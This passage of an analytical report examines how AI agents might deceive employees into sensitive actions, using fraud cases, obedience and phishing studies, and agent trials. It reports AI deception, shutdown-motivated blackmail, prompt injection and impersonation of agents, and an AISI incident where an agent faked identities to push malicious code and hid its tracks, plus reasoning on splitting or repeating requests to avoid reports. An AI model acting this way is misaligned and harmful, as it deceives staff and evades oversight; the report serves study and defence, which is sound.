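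Clorox puts the cost of repairing the damage at over $49 million, Business Today reports, and attributes most of its remaining losses to sales it missed when shipments stopped and shelves emptied. Its insurers have paid $100 million, according to The Record. Clorox could not have overlooked this harm, though little of it resembled a missing payment. On 14 August 2023, three days after the calls, the company disclosed unauthorised activity on its systems. An intruder who wanted to read files quietly for a year could have made the same calls and given Clorox much less reason to investigate them.

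### Phone records at Hewlett-Packard

In the Hewlett-Packard (HP) scandal of 2006, the deceivers wanted to obtain information, not to disrupt anything. The computer company's chair, Patricia Dunn, wanted to know which board member had been talking to journalists. Investigators working for HP called phone companies, posing as directors, employees and nine journalists, and obtained those people's private phone records. The scandal made "pretexting" a familiar word in the United States.

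The phone companies' customer service staff were the unwitting insiders here when the impostors dealt with a person rather than a website. Someone obtained the director Thomas Perkins's home phone records from AT&T by giving the last four digits of his Social Security number. To the company, it looked like a customer had passed the identity check and made a routine request for his own call records.

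One of HP's own security staff had seen enough of the operation to warn, in a February 2006 email, that the method was unethical and probably illegal. A customer service worker who saw only a request for a phone bill had no comparable reason to worry.

The deception came out because of what HP did with the results, and no phone company seems to have discovered it through its own records. In May 2006 Dunn told the board that the investigation had identified a director, George Keyworth, as a source of the leaks. Perkins resigned in protest. In August, after enquiries on Perkins's behalf, AT&T confirmed that someone had impersonated him to get his records. HP disclosed the affair publicly in September. Dunn resigned later that month, and HP paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case brought by California.

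Perkins's phone still worked, and AT&T still had his call records. If HP had used the records quietly, he would have had little reason to ask how it got them.

### When nothing goes missing

These frauds are strong evidence that employees with no disloyal motive regularly take sensitive actions for people who deceive them. The SEC documented this at nine companies, and the FBI receives tens of thousands of business email compromise complaints a year, even allowing for those from home buyers. But the evidence doesn't show how often such requests succeed, because hardly anyone counts the ones that employees refuse or ignore.

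The other finding, that most known frauds come to light fairly quickly because money goes missing, has weaker support. In 2025, the IC3 team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft. The FBI reports that the team froze $679 million of that, or 58%, which would have been impossible if most of those victims had waited months to report. But those incidents include other kinds of fraud, and they are likely to be the ones that victims noticed early. The SEC's cases show that even missing money can go unnoticed for weeks or months.

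The payment frauds all leave someone short of money. A supplier asks to be paid, or a bank notices where the money went. They will pursue the matter even if the deceived employee suspects nothing, so the company eventually has to re-examine a payment that everyone had thought was in order.

Many sensitive actions don't leave anyone missing money or information. An employee who sends a copy of a customer list still has the list. A program may run normally for months after a developer approves a harmful change to it. When the administrator in the first section's example extended a service account, the only immediate effect was that the account kept working, so no supplier would call to report a problem. A reviewer who later asked about the account would find that the log matched what the administrator said.

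Delay also affects what employees do next. The company that made 14 payments to a fake executive kept paying because nothing had shown that the first one was fraudulent. Someone usually notices a missing payment eventually, and the employee and employer then learn something about the pretext. But an administrator who hears nothing more about the service account will reasonably conclude that the request was fine and grant the next one a little more quickly.

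This limits what we can learn from fraud statistics about an AI agent that seeks access rather than money. The known cases are mostly those in which the harm became obvious, so they are a poor guide to how quickly people discover the rest. Few cases of quiet misuse of access are on record, but that doesn't show they are rare. HP's investigators deceived several phone companies to get information, and the matter became public largely because a director was angry enough to ask questions.

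## Why employees comply with plausible requests

Employees give most requests at work little scrutiny. The administrator in the first section's example and the clerks who paid fake suppliers judged a request by whether it fitted the job, the sender and the moment, without taking the time to investigate whether the reason given was true.

Employees also have reason to avoid refusing. Turning down a genuine request holds up a colleague's work, and the employee may have to explain why to a manager, but they may hear nothing for months after granting a harmful one.

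Suppose, for illustration, that one ticket in 10,000 gives a false reason and that checking a reason takes five minutes. An administrator who checked every ticket would spend more than 800 hours for each false one found, even if the checks caught every false reason. Few employers would want that. It is therefore sensible for administrators to believe tickets, although this leaves them open to the rare false one.

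### Belief as the default

In his truth-default theory of deception, the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) argues that people presume, without thinking about it, that what others tell them is basically honest. Levine adds on his website that the idea of doubting the speaker "does not even come to mind". On this view, the administrator never considered whether the ticket was truthful.

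He thinks people are better off with this default because most people are honest most of the time and, as he argues in IAI's *When to believe lies*, nobody could assess every piece of information as it arrived. Something has to trigger doubt, such as a known motive to lie, a shifty manner, a statement the listener already knows is false, or a warning from someone else, and the administrator's ticket contained none of these.

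Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares truth-default theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account, in which people judge whether a statement is true by weighing the information they have according to how much they think it reveals. An administrator who has seen dozens of honest tickets and has no other information would conclude that this one is probably honest too. Both theories predict that the administrator will grant the extension, but truth-default theory implies that a reason to become suspicious would have changed the outcome, while the adaptive lie detector account implies that better information about migrations would have changed it.

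Suspicion alone would not help employees much. A 2006 meta-analysis of lie detection research by Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those people knew they were supposed to spot lies, but an employee reading a ticket has had no such warning and has no face or voice to study.

The 54% figure applies to people judging a statement without special aids, but an administrator can look up whether a migration is scheduled, which is a much better test than whether the message feels honest.

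### The nurses and the telephoned order

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested whether nurses would follow a routine instruction despite a visible warning. A man the nurses did not know telephoned hospital wards, said he was a doctor, and ordered an urgent dose of an unfamiliar drug at twice the maximum on the label. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the dose. The pills were sugar, and a researcher stepped in before any patient took them.

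Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that about half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. These nurses seem to have deferred to someone they thought knew better. The others never noticed, and seem not to have checked, probably because giving patients medicine on a doctor's instructions is what nurses do all day. They are closer to the unwitting insider, since they had no doubts about the dose to set aside.

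Hofling's team also asked other nurses what they would do if they received such a call, and most said they would refuse. The gap between these answers and what nurses did when they got the call is a good reason to be wary of anyone's prediction, including an experienced administrator's, that they would spot a bad request.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got nearly the opposite result in 1977. The nurses in their study received a telephone order to give an overdose of Valium, a drug they knew well, and could talk to colleagues before acting. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, according to Get Revising's student revision page *Hofling et al. (1966)*.

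These groups are small, but the difference is far too big to be luck. Its cause is less clear. Rank and Jacobson changed both the drug and the chance to consult, so their result cannot show how much each contributed. Their caller also used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, which ought to have made refusal harder. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the 11 years between the studies.

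Knowing about Valium probably helped the nurses in two ways. They could see that the dose was dangerous, and, according to Simply Psychology, they could justify their defiance to the doctor by citing the harm to the patient. An employee with only a vague sense that something is wrong has no such argument.

This is encouraging for requests that look wrong to an expert, but less so for the administrator, whose ticket asked for an ordinary extension of an ordinary account. More expertise would only have confirmed that the request was ordinary. Asking a colleague would have helped only if the colleague happened to know the migration schedule.

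The nurses who noticed the overdose also had reasons to keep quiet. Gizmodo points out that their jobs were potentially at risk, and they had reason to believe that withholding the drug could do as much harm as giving it. Employers can address some of these concerns. Spector's *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions* describes research in which employees felt able to refuse an unethical request when they knew that higher management would support them. However, this support only helps employees who have already noticed a problem.

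### What makes a written request convincing

Phishing experiments resemble the modern workplace more closely, because researchers can vary a message and count how many people fall for it. Several experiments have used AI to write spear phishing messages, which are tailored to the recipient.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known early result, which is now mostly of historical interest. The experiment, first released in 2024 and later published in a journal, divided 101 participants into four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those sent emails by human experts, 54% of those sent fully automated AI emails, and 56% of those sent AI emails made with some human help. With about 25 people in each group, one extra click moves the rate by four points, so the experiment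 could not have detected a modest difference between the AI and the experts.

A much larger field test found lower click rates and a clear advantage for emails personalised by people over those personalised by AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested about 7,700 people at one university as part of its phishing training. They had AI models gather public information about each person and write an email based on it. Of the AI-personalised emails delivered, 10.4% drew a click (10.0% of those sent), compared with 3.7% for a generic AI-written email and 4.1% for a generic human-written one. Of the 99 people who received an email personalised by hand, 24 clicked.

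The recipients had received a briefing about phishing a week before the first email, but one in ten still clicked. The researchers used fairly small models that they could run on their own hardware, and a stronger model might well have narrowed the gap with the human writers. On the other hand, they had arranged for the university's spam filter to let every email through.

The two experiments differ in their participants, messages and models, so the fall from 54% to 10% does not show that people have become more careful. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful, and in both a tailored AI message did far better than the baseline.

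More information did not always make a message better. In the university test, the people with the most public information about them clicked least. Czybik and colleagues found that models given a lot of material paraphrased it and drifted off the subject, which made the emails less specific. People with a large public profile may also be warier of email, though they were not significantly less likely to click on the generic messages.

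In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied why details make a phishing email more or less convincing. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States, asked each about their job, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write phishing emails using four different amounts of that information. Participants, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was and said what they would do with it.

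| Information given to the model | Average rating out of 100 | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus a coworker's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

That detail has a real but modest effect. Participants said they found a message convincing when it described something they did often or used the tone of their office. A wrong detail could make it unconvincing, as when an email asked for lesson plans from someone who does not write any. The channel mattered mostly when it was wrong. Of the 62 comments about it, 58 were negative, including one from a participant who would expect to find a shared document in Microsoft Teams. Comments on urgency split almost evenly, with some people taking a deadline as a sign of importance and others as a sign of fraud.

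Participants were also often suspicious of what a message asked them to do. About three-quarters of their comments on the requested action were negative, and requests for passwords or sensitive documents drew particular suspicion. Participants also doubted routine requests that did not match their role or usual way of working. A request for something the employee does every day, made through the system they normally use for it, avoids most of these objections.

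*Engineered Persuasion* also found that, among people who said they would not click, a smaller share said they would report the email when it was more closely tailored to them. When the email mentioned only their workplace, 37% said they would report it and 14% would delete it. With the fullest detail, 28% said they would report it and 20% would delete it. If people behave this way at work, better-tailored emails also lead to fewer warnings for everyone else.

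Whether employees would comply is uncertain, since Hofling's study of nurses showed that people's answers on paper can be a poor match for what they do. The survey is therefore better evidence of the reasons people give than of how often they would comply. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) supports those reasons. Among 35 AI-written emails, participants were less suspicious of those that were more personalised and those with more credible senders.

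An email from inside the organisation starts out more credible than one from outside. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test on about 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written phishing emails that came from the same organisation worked as well as those written by communications professionals. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a request from a firm's own agent, but the resemblance is limited because clicking a link is a smaller step than extending an account or moving money.

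### Persuasion is a different task

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes.

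On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved people's agreement 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They beat members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Coaching helped the debaters at most a little, even though they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

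The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. An AI limited to human message length and speed only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was very well, whether or not the claims were accurate.

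Persuasion is of little use to an agent that wants a service account extended. Persuasion is an attempt to change a view someone already holds, often the opposite one, and in the policy experiments it took a median of 14 minutes. The administrator had no view about the service account. A request works if it gives the employee no reason to object, and one line can do that. Several hundred words arguing for a routine extension would probably seem odd and raise the doubt that the short ticket avoided.

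The results matter more once an employee hesitates. If the administrator had replied to ask which migration this was, the agent could have immediately given a detailed answer. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were poor at catching false details. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied to them. So an employee who questions the requester and gets a fluent answer may become more confident without being any better informed. The video call had a similar effect on the Arup employee.

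Persuasion on policy also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would do little to protect the administrator's firm, because the administrator has to believe the reason only long enough to grant the extension.

Weaker evidence suggests that gentle steering works better than open disagreement. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested AI assistants that were told to lead users towards bad decisions. The users tended to reject an assistant that contradicted their goals, and complied more when it seemed to agree with them and then reframed the choice. The study was a hackathon project in which language models played the users, so its finding is only a reasonable hypothesis about human employees.

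### When the requester is known to be an AI

Truth-default theory and most of the evidence on obedience concern how people respond to other people. Employees might respond differently to software, and experiments on AI supervisors suggest that people do, at least when the instruction is plainly unfair.

In one set of four online experiments, 1,701 people received instructions from either a human or an AI. In three of the experiments they played a human-resources officer who had to recommend a pay cut for an employee. They made a first recommendation, and then their supervisor told them to cut the pay by $4,151 because the employee was a single parent and would probably be absent more. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

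adherence = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (supervisor's figure − first choice)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the instruction, and 1 means they followed it completely. Someone who first suggested $1,000 and then raised the amount to about $1,756 would score 0.24. In the first experiment, the average score was 0.24 with the AI supervisor and 0.31 with the human one. In the fourth, where participants thought they were setting a real person's bonus, the averages were 0.29 with the AI and 0.40 with the human.

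People resisted both supervisors a good deal and the AI somewhat more, but the reason for the difference is less clear. When the researchers described the human supervisor as poor at empathy and planning, participants obeyed him no more than the AI, which suggests that they were responding to how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have. Yet giving the AI a human name, a human voice and supposed emotions made no difference to how much people obeyed it.

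Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people also followed moral advice less when it came from an AI, because they worried less about how it would judge them. In their experiments, people complied more with a more human-like AI, which seems to conflict with the pay-cut result. The difference may come from the kind of request or from how each team made its AI seem human.

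But other research finds that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's input to a person's because they expect it to be quick, consistent and unbiased. They also seem more open to its predictions than to its decisions. An agent that says an account will expire on Friday is making something closer to a prediction than a decision, or simply stating a fact about a system it works on. An employee might reasonably think the agent knows more about that than any colleague does.

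There is therefore little evidence on whether employees comply with plausible requests from AI agents they already work with. The supervisor experiments used strangers in brief online tasks and gave them a moral reason to hesitate. An employee who has processed an agent's tickets for a year has no such reason to hesitate over the next one, and has found the earlier ones genuine. Levine's theory and the adaptive lie detector account both suggest that this employee would comply, but the supervisor experiments do not test this.

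## How a request from an AI agent differs from a fraudster's

An AI agent can be behind a harmful work request in three ways. It may work for a criminal and pose as a colleague. It may belong to the employee's own organisation and give a false reason for the request. Or it may belong to the organisation but pass on a request from an outsider who has deceived it. The message may look much the same to the employee in each case, but checking the sender gives different results.

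| Route | What the employee gets wrong | Case in the earlier table | What a check on the sender finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside agent impersonates a colleague | Who is asking | 3 | A false identity |
| The organisation's own agent gives a false purpose | What the action is for | 4 | Nothing wrong |
| An outsider manipulates the organisation's agent | What the action is for and who started it | Mostly 4 | Nothing wrong, unless the check goes back to whoever instructed the agent |

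The manipulated agent belongs mostly in case 4 because it really did send the request. It may just be repeating a false reason that the outsider gave it.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published by a software security non-profit, also lists agents that an attacker has hijacked separately from "rogue agents" that misbehave on their own. Another entry covers people who approve harmful actions because an agent's polished explanation misled them, which could happen with either kind of agent.

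The outside impersonator is closest to ordinary fraud. AI helps criminals write tailored messages cheaply, but there is little sign so far that each message works better. According to the email-security company Mimecast, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods of breaking in. The report found no measurable rise in phishing's success rate. This evidence concerns criminals who used AI as an assistant, so it may not apply to agents that run a whole fraud.

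### A genuine sender with a false reason

An employee can expose a fraudster posing as an executive by calling the real one. But if an administrator receives a ticket from the firm's own AI agent, calling the team that runs the agent would only confirm that the agent sent it.

Case 4 is not new in principle, because a crooked manager can exploit the same weakness, but only recently has software been able to make such requests. An agent also doesn't risk dismissal or prison as a manager does, and its employer may have connected it to every team, whereas a manager usually has authority over only some of the staff.

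Some evidence suggests that an agent would give a false reason. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as a trading agent in a simulation, traded on an insider tip and then hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now several generations old. The test also differs from the administrator's case because the false account covered up something the agent had already done. Deployed systems have misled their users too, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) lists one that invented ticket numbers and review queues.

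Agents sometimes refuse to deceive. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers tried to misuse a group of AI agents. One agent, Ash, refused to send an email with a forged sender's address, even when a researcher presented it as a harmless exercise. But an agent that writes under its own name doesn't need to forge an address. Ash's refusals also depended partly on how someone worded the request. It sent another agent manipulative emails to try to get it to shut down, after a researcher planted that instruction in a document Ash consulted.

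### Knowledge of the organisation

The fraudsters in the SEC's cases first had to gather inside information about each company. An agent that handles a firm's email may already have this information.

In one test, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair, and the model used the affair to blackmail him. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's account that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when their goals required it. Anthropic designed these scenarios as stress tests, so they don't show how often this would happen in a real office.

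Blackmail is also very different from deceiving an unwitting insider, because the victim knows what is going on. The test is still relevant because the model read a mailbox and picked out the facts that served its aim. An agent would need the same ability in order to choose a false reason that fits the firm's real plans.

The extra knowledge probably gives only limited help. In Francia and colleagues' survey, personal and project details made phishing emails only modestly more convincing. The administrator was convinced by one line about a migration.

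A more serious objection is that an agent with this much access may not need an employee. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Fifth of UK Employees Share Passwords with AI* reports a survey by Dashlane, which sells password-management software. Of 1,000 UK workers, 19% had shared a login credential with an AI tool, and 15% had given one access to something and later found that it should not have had that access. Almost half of that 15% said the access was still active. Dashlane benefits from alarming findings, but even much lower figures would mean that many agents can do harm without deceiving anyone.

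A misbehaving agent has to go through an employee when the organisation has reserved a step for people, such as extending an account or releasing a payment, or when the step is physical. Restricting agents more effectively therefore makes employees more useful to an agent that misbehaves.

### An approved channel to staff

A fraudster outside the firm first has to get a message to an employee. According to the training company NINJIO, Verizon's 2026 report describes criminals who send chat requests from outside through Microsoft Teams and pose as the IT help desk. An employee may notice that such a request comes from an external account. A request from the firm's own AI agent comes from inside, so it lacks this sign.

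Some employers give AI agents human names, company email addresses and places on the organisational chart. National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace* describes this practice and warns that employees may be unable to tell an agent's emails from a person's. An employee who takes an agent named "Alex" for a human colleague is wrong about what the sender is, even though the account is genuine.

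There is limited evidence that such labels make people less careful. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which 1,261 managers received documents with planted errors. The researchers told them that the documents came from an unnamed AI tool, a human called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3, and counted 813 responses as reliable. The label made little difference across the whole sample, but managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee monitored the AI teammate's work 16% less intensively than the unnamed tool's. This result applies to only one subgroup, and reviewing a document is different from deciding whether to grant a request.

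Cost made a much bigger difference in the same experiment. In the control group, 98% of managers asked for an additional review when it was free, and 45% did when it carried a cost. An employee who checks a migration schedule also gives something up, even if it is only five minutes.

An agent may still be less convincing than a person. It cannot walk over to someone's desk, and in the pay-cut experiments people complied less with an unfair instruction from an AI supervisor than with one from a human. The Arup fraudsters used fake video to make up for not appearing in person. Few employees expect to meet anyone about a routine ticket, so an agent's physical absence probably matters more when the request is unusual.

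### Fifty requests

A fraudster who telephones help desks can make only so many calls in a day, whereas an agent can send 50 requests with little more effort than one. Suppose each has a 2% chance of success and a 5% chance that someone reports it. Suppose also that the requests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others. Then:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

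chance that nobody reports any = 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

At least one of the agent's requests will probably succeed, but somebody will almost certainly report one. The chance that at least one succeeds and nobody reports any is about 5%. Sending many requests therefore suits an agent that needs a single quick success much better than one that needs to stay unnoticed.

The result changes if the agent sends its requests one at a time and the first report stops the rest. Each request then has a 2% chance of ending the run in success, a 5% chance of ending it in a report and a 93% chance of leading to the next request:

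chance of success before any report = (0.02 ÷ 0.07) × (1 − 0.93⁵⁰) ≈ 28%

Sending more requests would barely help the agent, because even an unlimited number would raise its chance of success only to about 29%. That limit depends on how likely employees are to report a request compared with granting it.

If an agent sends 50 messages, one employee's report could plausibly help stop the rest. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long-running study, found that a large organisation could detect phishing quickly from employees' reports, with little extra work, and that employees kept reporting over time. But someone has to connect the reported message with the other 49 and block them. If the agent sent all 50 in the same minute, a report comes too late to stop them, though the firm may still be able to reverse any access already granted.

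The rule that one report stops everything also depends on employees seeing something worth reporting. A 5% reporting rate may be reasonable for a suspicious email but much too high for a ticket like the administrator's. If the rate is 0.5%, the rule lowers the agent's chance of success only from 64% to 57%.

The 2% success rate is also an assumption. The nearest measured figures are median click rates in simulated phishing, which were 1.4% by email and 2% by phone or text message, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a company announcement. At 1.4%, an agent making 50 independent requests would have about a 51% chance of at least one success. But an agent inside the firm is asking for something other than a click, so the true rate could be well above or below 2%.

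The weakest assumption is probably that employees respond independently. Fifty employees of one firm have had the same training and may be reading nearly identical tickets, so they will tend to respond alike. If they all responded identically, the agent's chance of any success would fall to 2%, and the chance that nobody reported it would rise to 95%.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. If one firm in ten had a lax approval process where each request succeeded 20% of the time, and requests to the other nine always failed, the average success rate would still be 2%. But an agent that sent 50 requests to one randomly chosen firm would have only about a 10% chance of any success, although it would almost certainly succeed if that firm were the lax one.

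| Assumptions for 50 requests with an average 2% chance of success | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent, and reports change nothing | 64% |
| Independent, and the first report stops the rest (5% reporting rate) | 28% |
| Independent, and the first report stops the rest (0.5% reporting rate) | 57% |
| One firm in ten is lax, and reports change nothing | 10% |
| All employees respond alike | 2% |

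### Asking again

A requester can also keep asking the same person. Criminals already do this by sending people many prompts to approve a login. These prompts appeared in 14% of the social-engineering incidents in Verizon's 2025 report, according to the security company DomainTools. Software can repeat a request at almost no cost, without the embarrassment that might stop a person.

A requester who learns from each refusal has a further advantage. Ash refused the researcher's planted instructions about half the time. The researcher then reworded the instruction, sometimes using what Ash had said when refusing, and Ash eventually complied in every case. This was a person persuading an AI agent, so the result is weak evidence of how employees would respond. But it does show another way in which requests can fail to be independent, this time to the requester's advantage.

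It is less clear whether agents would be this persistent on their own. The software in Shapira and colleagues' trial prompted each agent every 30 minutes to look for things to do, and agents could also schedule their own tasks, but they rarely used these opportunities. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. The trial took place in February 2026, and newer agents may need less prompting, since developers want agents that can finish long tasks.

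Repetition is also a clue for the employee. An administrator who has turned down an extension four times may well wonder why the agent is still asking.

### One task, several employees

An agent could instead divide the task among several employees. Suppose the agent in the administrator's firm is trying to move customer records somewhere it has no permission to put them. The administrator extends the service account, someone in another team approves more storage, and a third person approves a regular transfer between two systems. All three tickets mention the data migration, and each employee grants a kind of request they grant most weeks.

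The harm comes from the three tickets combined, and none of the employees sees all three. The administrator could check the first ticket carefully and still not learn about the other two.

Intelligence officers have used people in this way, as when Safo had the journalist Krantzl provide an innocent introduction at a ski resort. An agent could do it more easily because it can write every ticket and keep track of who has granted what. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) says that agents can coordinate social-engineering campaigns, and describes systems in which one agent hands out parts of a task to others. But handing work to other software is much easier than getting several employees to do their parts unknowingly. There seem to be no published experiments on using employees this way, so the case for this risk rests on reasoning.

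Dividing a task among employees also gives the agent worse odds than repeating one request. An agent that makes the same request 50 times needs only one success, whereas a divided task fails if any part fails. If each of the three employees has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is about 73%. If each has a 2% chance, it is less than one in 100,000. Dividing a task therefore works only when the requests are so ordinary that employees nearly always grant them. Employees also have the least reason to report such requests.

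Agents leave records, which gives defenders an advantage. Three tickets from one agent about a migration that nobody has planned would look odd together. But someone has to compare them, and the three employees who received them may work in teams that never read each other's tickets.

*Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* argues that when an AI tool recommends an action and an employee carries it out, the log usually records only the employee's decision. The agent's own account is not a reliable substitute for the missing record. In the February trial, Ash reported that it had deleted a secret from its email, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox.

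### When an outsider deceives the agent first

An outsider who deceives an organisation's agent can exploit its position inside the organisation. Shapira and colleagues' trial is the fullest public test of how easily this can happen. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse agents that had their own email accounts, long-term memory and broad control of their own virtual machines. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system for personal AI assistants, and used either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. People and agents talked mainly on Discord, a chat platform.

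Urgency and a plausible task were often enough to get an agent to disclose information. One researcher, who had no authority over Ash, complained about a lost email, said that time was short and asked for a list of recent messages to help find it. Ash gave him the details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused when asked directly for a Social Security number contained in an email, but disclosed the number when the researcher asked for the whole message.

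Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Varonis sells data-security products, so it has an interest in the result. The company built an OpenClaw agent to manage a realistic business inbox and ran it with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A message from an outside Gmail account, supposedly from the team lead, asked for access to a company system during an emergency. The agent found the passwords and access keys in the mailbox and sent them, even when it had strict instructions to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

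The agent also complied with a calm, routine request for a customer list, sending the details of 247 companies. But it recognised a malicious login request and stopped before granting consent. Varonis ran only four scenarios and does not say how many times it repeated each, so the test does not establish a failure rate. Still, the agent's behaviour resembles that of employees, who are more suspicious of requests that look like attacks than of those that look like work.

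In both tests the agent handed over the information, so the outsider didn't need an employee. To exploit an employee, the outsider has to get the agent to pass something on to them. Varonis warns that a compromised agent could email staff from a trusted company account, but did not test this.

Shapira and colleagues describe a test in which a researcher changed her Discord display name to that of the owner of Ash, an AI agent. Ash noticed the impersonation in the channel where they had been talking, because the account's underlying ID had not changed. When she opened a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted her as the owner. It followed her instructions to delete its memory files and give her administrative access.

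After the main two weeks, Natalie Shapira impersonated the owner again and falsely told Ash that a named person was threatening to harm him. She told Ash to warn all its email contacts, and it did. The false warning came from Ash's real address, so recipients who checked the sender would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers meant to show that such failures can happen and did not measure how often. They had also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which says that its agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to them. Some agents resisted other attempts. In one, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly rejected the email, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the email said the impostor controlled, which was much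 the same mistake the Arup employee had made.

Within minutes, several of the people who received Ash's warning contacted Shapira to ask about it. They worked with experimental agents, and the message was alarming and strange. An accounts clerk who received an ordinary invoice from the firm's purchasing agent would have much less reason to ask.

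## What AI agents have done to real people

The best-documented attempt by an AI agent to trick a stranger into a sensitive action took place in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing how well several models could hack. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

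### The maintainer and the invented supporters

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times, using seven models and two networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

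In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

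Open-source maintainers may be volunteers, but they are in much the same position as the employees in earlier sections. They review proposed changes all the time, and approving one is sensitive because other people will run the code. The attempt belongs mainly in case 3 of the earlier table, in which the person is wrong about who is asking, though the agent also disguised what the code was for. Like the fake colleagues on Arup's video call, the invented supporters made it seem that several people agreed when one party controlled them all.

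The agent also sent messages and files directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, and The Record reports that it sent phishing emails to real developers. One member of the public suspected that the agent's code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, so they ran the code, in a sense, without being deceived.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions seem to have been different. Henrys's *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities* reports that, according to OpenAI, both involved using the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden. That description doesn't mention any attempt to persuade anyone.

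AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. AISI discovered the incident partly by luck, since the false identities did not set off the alarm. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

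### How much the counts can support

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). AISI recorded none in the 44 runs across the other five models.

These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions arose mainly from one sustained line of activity, so the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent decisions to deceive someone.

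The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. They had about nine runs each on average. Suppose a model oversteps in one run out of ten, and that its runs are independent:

chance of nine runs without an unsanctioned action = 0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

Such a model could easily have come through AISI's test looking harmless.

### The conditions of the test

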